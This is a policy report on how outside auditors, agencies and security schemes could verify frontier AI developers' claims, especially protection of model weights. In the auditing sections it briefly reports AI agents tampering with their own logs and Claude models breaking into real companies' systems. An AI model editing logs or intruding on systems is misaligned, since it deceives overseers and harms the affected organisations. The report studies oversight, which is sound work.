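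METR's November assessment falls between the last two. METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but it worked from data and interviews that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. The assessment studied research speed, so an agency can't take it as evidence that Anthropic's weights are safe from theft.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on developers' employees to explain what the records mean. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do that.

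OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigators. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that each gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

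Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni said the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

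OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

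Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company hasn't published the details of the violations. A company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and a government that worries about insider threats should want it to. But the effect on other employees may be much the same whoever is right. An OpenAI employee who gets a question from an evaluator will probably think harder about whether to answer, and the evaluator won't know what they left out.

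The law offers limited help to employees who share information with outside evaluators. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the Act to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to an outside evaluator. Developers could solve much of this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluator arrives, what staff may share and who settles doubtful cases.

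### Measuring without the developer's help

Anyone with a paid account can gather some evidence about a model without the developer's permission, by giving it a set of tasks and counting how often it cheats. Suppose a testing company did this with two models from the same developer, and the expensive one cheated in 5 runs out of 100 while the cheaper one cheated in 40. The developer's safety framework might not reveal that difference, since one framework can cover both models. Besides deciding whether it trusts the developer, an agency needs to know which model it is getting and whether a cheaper one might replace it later.

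Such figures wouldn't transfer directly to government systems, where the instructions and software around the model differ. An agency would do better to run similar tasks on its own version than to base a purchase on an outsider's ranking.

Even a very low cheating rate wouldn't tell the agency who can copy the model's weights.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reason to publish little about their security, because the details help attackers. A document that named a company's monitoring software, the activity that sets off an alarm and the employees who can approve an export would give a foreign intelligence service a list of obstacles to get around and people to recruit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk as one reason Anthropic doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. The other reason is that some information, such as details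 of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a sound way to judge a cipher, but it only partly applies to a company. A large network changes every week and always has undiscovered flaws, so hiding its layout delays attackers.

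A buyer doesn't need to know how a developer's defences are laid out. The developer could publish which kinds of attacker it aims to keep out, when outsiders last tested its defences, and how many serious break-ins it had last year. An attacker would gain little from this information, provided the company fixed any weakness before disclosing it.

Developers can disclose details that must stay secret in confidence, but every extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal them. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at the expense of METR, an AI evaluator, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Governments aren't necessarily safer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check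 records on about 21.5 million people. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and leaving it there.

The security argument also applies to less of what developers withhold than it might seem to. Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company is entitled to keep such trade secrets from its rivals, but an agency that only wants to use Claude isn't a rival. Outsiders can't tell whether a passage was redacted to stop a spy or to avoid embarrassment, so it helps to have an evaluator who has read the passage and can report whether it mattered.

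A federal buyer could ask for more than the public gets without making the developer write anything new. SB 53 already requires any company that redacts its framework to keep the full version for five years, and the Pentagon could make access to that version a condition of a contract.

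## How would an outside check of a developer's security work?

An auditor would take a specific claim about a developer's security, check it against records and network traffic, and try to break the security control it describes. They would then report how confident they are in the result and how long it should remain valid. An audit could show whether a company keeps its promises, which reading its safety framework wouldn't, even unredacted. No leading developer seems to have published such an audit of how it protects its model weights, though researchers have worked out most of the method.

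### Five levels of security

An auditor needs a standard to measure a developer against, and the best-known one for model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover of the building. It estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then sorted defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker they should usually stop.

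| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login, and a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, software that makes weights hard to copy, tests of what an insider could steal |
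| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, repeated attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Protection against employees starts at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2. SL3 also includes NIST SP 800-171, the source of the 110 requirements in CMMC level 2. A contractor that applied all 110 to the machines holding its weights would meet only one of the dozens of items in SL3.

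RAND described the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

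The levels cover only the theft and copying of weights. A developer could reach SL4 and still fail to stop a saboteur from poisoning its training data, so an agency worried about errors in its port reports needs other tests too.

RAND has since extended the levels to cover algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build a better model. These insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to let American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The think tank IFP has proposed a national programme with the same goal.

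Turning the levels into a formal standard has been slower. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, ordinary standards don't transfer easily, partly because monitoring tools that work on an office network may not cope with the volume of traffic. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a standard for SL5 and a data-centre framework from CAISI, which is progress but doesn't oblige any developer to follow a standard.

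### Where developers stand

Little public evidence shows which level any company has reached. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker added that nobody had stated this publicly.

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to protect the weights of its more capable models from most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It did not claim to stop nation-states with new kinds of attack, or "sophisticated insiders", because that would take more security investment than it had yet made. It defined these insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary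 access. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state.

By that account, Anthropic was between SL2 and SL3 in February, since SL3 requires protection against insiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

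Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and that it names SL4. This doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else has met the recommendation, and all of these details come from Anthropic itself.

### The auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest method for checking such accounts. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". For example, they might verify a claim that exporting the weights requires a second person's approval, then evaluate whether that control is good enough for SL3.

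Some of the proposal's many authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could be hired to do these audits. These authors have a stake in the proposal, but they also know from their work what developers tend to withhold.

The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would assess the whole company, because an auditor who correctly assesses one part can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may protect its public interface well but leave a research cluster exposed. It may also change a model's settings after the audit, or combine two tools that are safe only when used separately.

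An auditor who examines the flagship product can also miss a riskier model that only employees use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a stronger internal model in August and no plans to release it, so customers couldn't test it.

Auditors need to examine all of a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. If the company can't explain what some of its chips were doing last month, it may be hiding a model or not know what its staff are running.

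### Four levels of assurance

A certificate should distinguish a three-week review from a three-year investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on the audit. The levels don't measure how secure the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its security is very poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Independence | Rough cost |
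|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, company statements, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | One team, which discloses its conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Accredited auditors with varied income, and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer | $1 million or more |
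| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Several accredited auditors, whom someone other than the developer pays | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

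At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. The audit can reveal an obvious gap between a policy and the documents meant to carry it out, but not whether staff follow those documents. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness, selective reporting and failures of basic security controls, but still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively lying.

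AAL-3 should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 should hold up even against a company with plenty of money and a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because evaluators can already carry it out and it gives better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They also want requirements to grow with the supply of auditors, because impossible requirements encourage people to cut corners.

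Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be defined as those that, in the past year, built a system no more than three months behind the best available. These developers' models are likely to pose new risks first, which justifies a more expensive check. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very unsure of both dates.

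AAL-1 is a reasonable baseline for testing how a model behaves but a poor one for security, because most of the security evidence at that level comes from the company's own statements. An agency worried about theft should treat AAL-2 as the minimum.

### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon that no single employee can copy its model's weights, and an auditor has several months to check whether this is true. The steps for checking this claim would also work for many other security claims.

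The auditor first has to make the claim precise. "The weights" could mean one model or every saved version of every model, including internal ones and backups. "Employee" might leave out contractors, AI agents and staff at cloud companies. Cloud staff matter because developers often serve models from other companies' data centres. Anthropic, for instance, offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and had a separate version of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret networks.

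A better version of the claim would be that no person or AI agent can use one person's accounts to move a usable copy of any listed model out of approved storage unless a second person approves first. The word "usable" matters because someone could take the file in a hundred small pieces. The auditor and the developer should agree on this wording, and on what would count as a failure, before testing starts.

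Published security controls often cover less than a buyer assumes. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights, which makes theft harder. But approving access is different from approving export, and an employee with legitimate access may be able to work with the weights without a second person present.

The auditor would then read the **documents**, starting with a list of every place where the developer stores weights. To find copies missing from the list, the auditor could compare it with storage bills and search the network for files of about the right size. The auditor would also need the design of the approval system, the names of everyone who can change it, and the rules for emergency access. Emergency access is a weak point because many companies let an engineer skip normal approval when a service is down.

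The **logs** should show whether staff follow the rules. Suppose they record 5,000 transfers in a year, of which 2% had no second approval. If the auditor checks 100 transfers at random, the chance of finding at least one of the bad ones is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

That is a decent test for sloppiness, but if only one of the 5,000 transfers was a theft, the same sample has a 2% chance of including it. The auditor should have software compare all 5,000 approvals with separate records of network traffic. Any large transfer without an approval would need an explanation, as would any approval given after the transfer or within two seconds.

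In **interviews** without managers present, the auditor could ask engineers what they do when the usual approver is asleep. One engineer may mention a shared account that isn't in any document. The auditor should then ask that engineer to log in and show how it works, because people misremember procedures and sometimes describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do.

The live test is the most important part. The auditor would put a dummy file the size of the real weights in the same storage, with the same protections. A cooperating employee would then try to copy it from each cluster using only their own accounts. They could try to approve their own request, create a second account, or copy the file slowly enough to avoid an alarm. An administrator should try too, because administrators can often change the rules that stop everyone else.

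The test should also measure how the security team responds. Limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic uses, mainly give the team time to act. At 10 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 56 hours to leave. That is plenty of time to stop a thief if someone reads the alert on the first day, but the transfer could finish over a long weekend if nobody checks the alerts.

Suppose researchers set up one cluster in a hurry, and an administrator there can switch off the approval rule, copy the dummy file and switch the rule back on. The claim is then false, even if every other cluster passed. The developer could remove that power from the administrator, and the auditor would then repeat the test on every cluster, since others may have the same flaw.

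If the second round went well, the auditor could conclude at AAL-2 that nobody in the tests could have exported a listed model by acting alone during March. The conclusion should mention the earlier failure and anything the auditor didn't test, such as staff at a cloud company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version of the full findings, while the public gets a summary.

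The result also needs an expiry date. Six months would be sensible, because access rights change often. The auditor should reopen the case sooner if the developer adds a storage cluster, replaces the approval software, gives someone new administrator powers or suffers a break-in. A new model would need a check before being added to the list.

Passing this test would still leave some ways to steal the weights. Two employees could work together, or a hacker could take over two people's accounts. The developer might still fall well short of SL3.

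### What a stricter audit buys

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a pass should raise an agency's confidence. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer's claim is true. Suppose also that a true claim passes an audit 95% of the time, and that a false claim passes a quick audit 30% of the time but a stricter one only 5% of the time.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 would be true and 665 of those would pass. With the quick audit, 90 of the 300 false claims would also pass, so the chance that a claim is true once it has passed is:

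665 / (665 + 90) ≈ 88%

With the stricter audit, only 15 false claims would pass:

665 / (665 + 15) ≈ 98%

The agency's remaining doubt falls from about one in eight to one in 45. One in eight may be fine for a chatbot that helps with travel forms, but the stricter audit is probably worth another few hundred thousand dollars for a model whose theft would help an enemy's hackers.

The agency's confidence after an audit depends heavily on its starting estimate. If it had begun with 30% confidence, a pass would raise that to only 58% after the quick audit and 89% after the stricter one. If it had begun with 70%, a failure would cut its confidence to 14% after the quick audit and 11% after the stricter one.

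Two passes of the quick audit would raise confidence from 70% to about 96% if their results were independent. The true figure would be lower, because a second auditor who reads the same misleading documents will probably make the same mistake.

Nobody knows the real pass rates for audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would help, although two auditors can agree and still both be wrong. A developer's board could estimate the rates more directly by secretly switching off a control on a test system and recording how often auditors notice.

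### Protecting secrets from the auditor

An auditor who knows how to get past a developer's defences becomes a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues propose precautions such as background checks and monitored company laptops. The developer can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees everything. Companies already do something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets but takes no part in commercial decisions.

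How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix that relates types of access to risk. The test with the dummy file requires less access because the auditor never has to see the real weights. A search for a backdoor in the model could require much deeper access.

Some techniques could let an auditor check secret information without reading it. In one trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a tool called PySyft ran evaluations inside a sealed area of an Nvidia chip, so each side kept its material private. So far this has worked only on small systems that aren't in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data, but they are still too slow for routine use on large models.

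Outsiders can also do damage by accident. In the July incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems, a test environment run by a third party had internet access by mistake. Anthropic has since asked organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. A security auditor should take similar care, because an attempt to steal a dummy file could knock a real service offline or leave a weakness in the network that a real thief could use.

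### Systems that keep changing

An audit of Anthropic that ended in March 2026 would have been out of date by the summer, because the company spent the spring changing who could access its weights and what could leave its clusters. Those changes probably made the weights safer, but another company could just as easily make its weights less safe by rushing to open a new data centre.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. An annual or twice-yearly review may be enough for management and safety culture. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should monitor the fastest-changing settings continuously. If an important assumption stops being true, the certificate should be suspended automatically until an auditor has checked again.

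It is hard to decide which changes should reopen the audit. If every software update did, the certificate would almost never be valid and staff would start ignoring the warnings. If only major changes did, someone could invalidate the result by changing one line in the approval system. There is no agreed rule yet. For the claim about copying weights, the auditor could at least get an alert whenever the approval rule changes or a large file appears outside approved storage.

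### Deliberate deception

A dishonest developer could show the auditor five clusters and never mention a sixth. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, because the auditor has to check what is shown and also find out whether anything is missing. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are weak against this kind of deception.

Auditors could use compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. A large secret training run would leave a gap between the two. But copying a finished model takes almost no computing power, so an employee who carried the weights out on a portable drive would barely affect the figures. To detect such copying, auditors would have to rely more on physical searches, network records and people willing to talk.

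That is why the proposal includes rewards for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, surprise inspections. It also has auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This rule is useful because a company could otherwise hide its worst problem by calling it confidential.

The deceiver could also be a model, like the agents that tampered with their own logs in OpenAI's July incident. Logs that an agent can edit are very weak evidence for the claim about copying weights, so they should go immediately to a separate system that neither the developer's staff nor its models can change. This wouldn't catch a monitoring device compromised before the audit began, so AAL-4 includes taking apart samples of hardware to look for tampering.

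### Audits that certify paperwork

An audit can fail even when nobody forges documents. Brundage and colleagues worry that once developers know exactly what is on the checklist, they will work on those items and neglect other weaknesses. They draw on three cases from other industries. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and American regulators let Boeing do much of the certification of the 737 MAX itself.

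A company's policy can also require a control that isn't working in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure. An auditor who only read the filter policy and interviewed the people who wrote it would probably have passed the company. Sending a few forbidden requests through the contractors' system would have had a good chance of revealing the gap.

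It is especially easy to certify that a human approval step exists, but hard to judge how well it works. When Claude writes a command that an employee hasn't approved in advance, the employee usually has to review it before it runs. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because staff almost never see one. Similarly, if 999 out of 1,000 requests to export the weights are legitimate, the second person who approves them may stop reading them.

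Auditors can reduce these problems by working more like penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. They need permission to follow unexpected leads and change the audit's scope midway. To test the export rule, an auditor could send 50 approvers a request with an obvious flaw and count how many accept it. If 40 did, the developer would have almost no protection from an insider, even with complete approval records.

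## Who should check the developers?

No existing organisation could check a frontier developer's security well on its own. Private auditors should probably do most of the checking, provided the developer doesn't choose them. They would also need the NSA's knowledge of how foreign spies operate, and a law or contract that obliges the developer to give them access.

The main candidates are the developer's own auditors, private auditors, a civilian body such as CAISI, and two security agencies, the NSA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The DCSA inspects contractors that hold classified information.

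| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Classified threat information | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially everything | Good on ordinary security | Weak | Only with clearances | Through the company's board |
| Private auditors | What the developer grants | High but scarce | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Only with clearances | None |
| CAISI | Models, sometimes without safeguards | High on models, less proven on company security | Takes no fees from developers, but answers to the White House | Yes | None |
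| NSA | By invitation | Very high on break-ins | Also a user of the models | Yes, and it collects much of it | None over ordinary commercial work |
| DCSA | Sites that hold classified information | High on guarding secrets, probably low on AI | Part of the Pentagon, a customer | Yes | Can end a company's classified work |

### What other industries have tried

The best evidence on outside checks comes from older industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares American schemes that make private organisations protect something dangerous or sensitive. It counts seven schemes but lists eight, covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services (FedRAMP), defence contractors' computers (DFARS) and contractors' classified information. It also draws on 17 interviews held in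 early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at AI developers, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

Several of the schemes exist because a company doesn't bear all the harm when its security fails. If a thief takes chemicals from a plant and makes a bomb, people outside the company die. Similarly, if a spy copies a model that is good at hacking, the developer loses a trade secret, but hospitals and power companies may be hacked.

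Mitch and colleagues conclude that a scheme needs four elements, and that compliance suffers when any of them is weak. The first is leadership and capacity, meaning an organisation with enough legal authority, staff and expertise to run the scheme. The other three are security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and a means of enforcement, such as fines or the loss of a contract.

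Requirements can specify a method or only a result. A specified method is easier to enforce, but companies may comply with it and stop thinking. The chemical rules set 18 results instead, so a university could lock the one building that held dangerous chemicals without fencing the whole campus. But someone competent then has to judge whether the lock is good enough.

The study's clearest finding comes from 2019, when Pentagon auditors checked a sample of contractors that had vouched for their own cybersecurity and found that some hadn't set up multifactor authentication. That led the department towards outside assessments under CMMC, but it suspended those assessments this July.

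The electricity grid comes closest to success. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry created a body, now called NERC, to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't follow them, and NERC itself asked for legal backing. After an even larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable and let NERC penalise companies that broke them, while the industry kept its role in writing them. Government auditors still found gaps in NERC's cybersecurity standards in 2019.

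The health-records scheme did much worse. It covers more than a million organisations, and in its early years the health department mostly let them assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. At one point there were 60 investigators, about one for every 16,000 organisations.

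An AI scheme would be much easier to run because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The same 60 people would provide ten inspectors for each of six companies. But they would need rarer skills than the health inspectors, and a steady budget. The scheme's legal authority could also lapse, as happened in 2023 to the chemical scheme, which the government can no longer enforce.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which scheme produced the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the companies protected themselves. Their evidence is stronger on what gets companies to follow rules than on whether those rules keep spies out.

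### The developer's own auditors

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies and financial firms normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a frontier developer could set one up. The team could check the company's models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions.

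Internal auditors are well suited to checking how a company protects its model weights, because that protection depends mostly on the surrounding systems. They can use ordinary IT audit skills, and their findings stay valid for longer than the results of model tests. They could review access lists every week, and the company wouldn't have to share its secrets with anyone new.

Such a team might have helped OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, when different groups of staff each saw part of the problem. An auditor who could read everyone's records might have put those parts together, but only if the auditor had looked at the right records in time.

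Internal auditors lack independence because their careers depend on the company, and a founder who dominates the board could suppress a bad report. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team that combines a permanent chief auditor with outside specialists. This adds expertise and some independence from the company, but an agency that buys the model still has no right to see the findings.

Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice already have a reason to build internal assurance teams, because they must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks properly. An outside auditor could then save time by starting from the internal team's records and retesting a sample.

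### Private auditors

Private auditors can usually hire specialists faster than a government can, and those that work for several developers can compare them. But they see only what the developer agrees to show. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method for AI reviews in general, and also names weak incentives and limited resources as constraints on them.

An auditor also has a reason to go easy on a developer that pays it. With so few frontier developers, losing one client could cost a specialist firm a large part of its income. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay, but only from their third level of assurance upwards. It would be better to start at a lower level. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and change them every few years.

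The public body would also have to check the auditors. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used in the payment-card scheme found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Even an AI auditor acting in good faith could make the same mistake.

Auditors' lack of classified information is harder to fix. A private auditor may not know that a foreign intelligence service has just found a way into a particular brand of network equipment. Mitch and colleagues suggest that agencies give developers "tearlines", short declassified warnings that leave out how the government learned of a threat. Agencies could send auditors the same warnings and give a few of them clearances to see the details.

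### CAISI or another civilian body

CAISI already has working relationships with developers, and its staff can work with classified information. It doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it could assign private auditors and judge their work without an obvious financial conflict. But its public record is mostly in testing models, and it would need to hire people who can inspect a company's networks.

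CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed some cheaper steps. It wants CAISI or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to receive sensitive reports about AI capabilities and incidents and pass them to agencies that can act on them. For instance, an evaluator that found a model unusually good at hacking could tell CAISI, which would alert the Department of Homeland Security.

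Most of CSET's proposals aim to help developers. Agencies would share threat intelligence and security practices, national laboratories would keep testing models against classified data on weapons, and CAISI would bring experts together to agree on good risk management. These measures could make model weights harder to steal, but a buyer couldn't use them to check whether a particular company had followed the advice.

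CSET's whistleblower line would help a buyer more. Employees could tell a government body when their company's actions didn't match its promises, with legal protection against retaliation and perhaps compensation for damage to their careers. An engineer who knew that the two-person rule for exporting weights didn't work on one cluster could report it without waiting for an auditor to ask. CSET also wants legal protection for outside researchers, since a company can otherwise suspend their accounts for testing its models.

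Political interference is a serious risk with any government inspector. The White House has already had one CAISI director removed over his ties to Anthropic. A president could send inspectors to punish one developer, or tell them to leave a friendly one alone. Fixed inspection dates, identical tests for every developer and a right of appeal would make this harder. Mitch and colleagues' design for a regulator has a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. That helps, but a president whose party controls the Senate might still fill the board with allies. Private auditors with secure contracts are therefore useful even where a public body is in charge.

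### The NSA's break-in teams

The NSA has knowledge that private auditors can't buy. Some government red teams use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. Government teams can also run longer tests. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise against a civilian agency by a team from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Private break-in tests typically last two or three months, which is too short to show whether defenders would notice an intruder who waits for six.

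The NSA already offers free security services to defence contractors and could extend them to more AI developers. But it would have to overcome a shortage of people, because government red teams are in high demand and CISA's lost staff in early 2025. Developers may also worry that officials will see their trade secrets or use the findings against them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises are a good way to build trust and fix problems, but they don't test whether the defenders would notice a real attack.

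The larger problem is that the NSA is both customer and inspector. An agency that badly wants a new model has a reason to approve it. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so if it found a flaw in widely used software while inspecting a developer's network, it might prefer to keep quiet.

Both conflicts are manageable if the NSA carries out the attack but doesn't write the verdict. Its team could try to reach the dummy file in the weight storage while an outside auditor watched and kept the results. The agreement should also require the NSA to tell the developer about every weakness it finds there.

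### Facility clearances and foreign owners

The DCSA already has the kind of authority over some companies that a security inspector would need. A company must have a facility clearance before it can handle classified information. *FOCI Mitigation for Companies In-Process for a Facility Clearance*, published by the DCSA's predecessor, the DSS, defines this clearance as an administrative decision that a company is eligible for classified information of a certain category. The company's senior managers and any employees who handle the information need personal clearances. The DCSA reviews how the company protects the information, and the company can lose its classified work if it protects it badly.

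The company must also disclose foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), because a foreign investor could use its power over the company to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. Even a minority stake can raise this concern. According to National Security Law Firm, the DCSA also considers board seats, debt and informal influence.

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign investor has only a small stake, the board may only have to promise to keep the investor away from classified information. Daeryun Law describes the strictest arrangements, in which American citizens run the business as proxy holders or trustees and the foreign owner keeps only its financial interest. This matters for frontier developers because funds from Gulf states have invested in several of them.

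Foreign-ownership checks may soon reach more companies. The Department of Defense (2024) has a policy for examining who ultimately owns certain contractors and subcontractors, and the law firm PilieroMazza reports that a proposed rule would extend duties concerning foreign ownership, control or influence across the defence industry. These checks could reveal an investor with links to a foreign government, but not an employee with such links.

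Ownership and staff raise different problems. A researcher born in India who has become an American citizen can get a clearance, although relatives abroad may slow the investigation, but one who is still an Indian citizen can't, with rare, limited exceptions. The company can still hold a facility clearance, since only people who work with the secrets have to qualify. A developer could therefore have a small cleared team run its model on a secret network while its other researchers train the next model elsewhere.

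That flexibility is also why the scheme wouldn't do much to protect the weights. The DCSA inspects the protection of classified information, and a commercial model's weights normally aren't classified, so its inspectors would have little reason to visit the research cluster. If the government classified the weights to bring them under the scheme, everyone who worked with them would need a clearance, and the developer could hardly keep serving the same model to the public.

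Suppose 100 employees have access to a developer's model weights and 30 of them aren't American citizens. A clearance requirement would exclude those 30, perhaps including the people who know the training system best. Mitch and colleagues describe a milder alternative, in which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would check employees for links to foreign intelligence services and report its findings to the company, which would then decide who gets access. These checks could cover all 100 employees, but the DCSA would need new legal authority, and it had a substantial backlog of investigations in 2025.

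Agencies could also screen names against security databases, as they do for port workers. The old chemical scheme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism this way. But a database can flag an innocent person, and it won't contain someone a spy has just recruited. Rules that stop any one employee from copying the weights should come first, because they protect against citizens and non-citizens alike.

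### RAND's four options for frontier AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to organise the checks. Their ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Option | Who runs it | Who takes part | How it checks | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | A stronger CAISI | All developers of high-risk models | Government audits, inspections and break-in tests | High |
| Approval for federal use | FedRAMP, with a new AI branch | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Accredited outside assessors | Medium |
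| Industry certification | A new consortium | Developers that choose to join | Accredited outside auditors | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Agencies and companies | Whoever wants to | No common check | Low |

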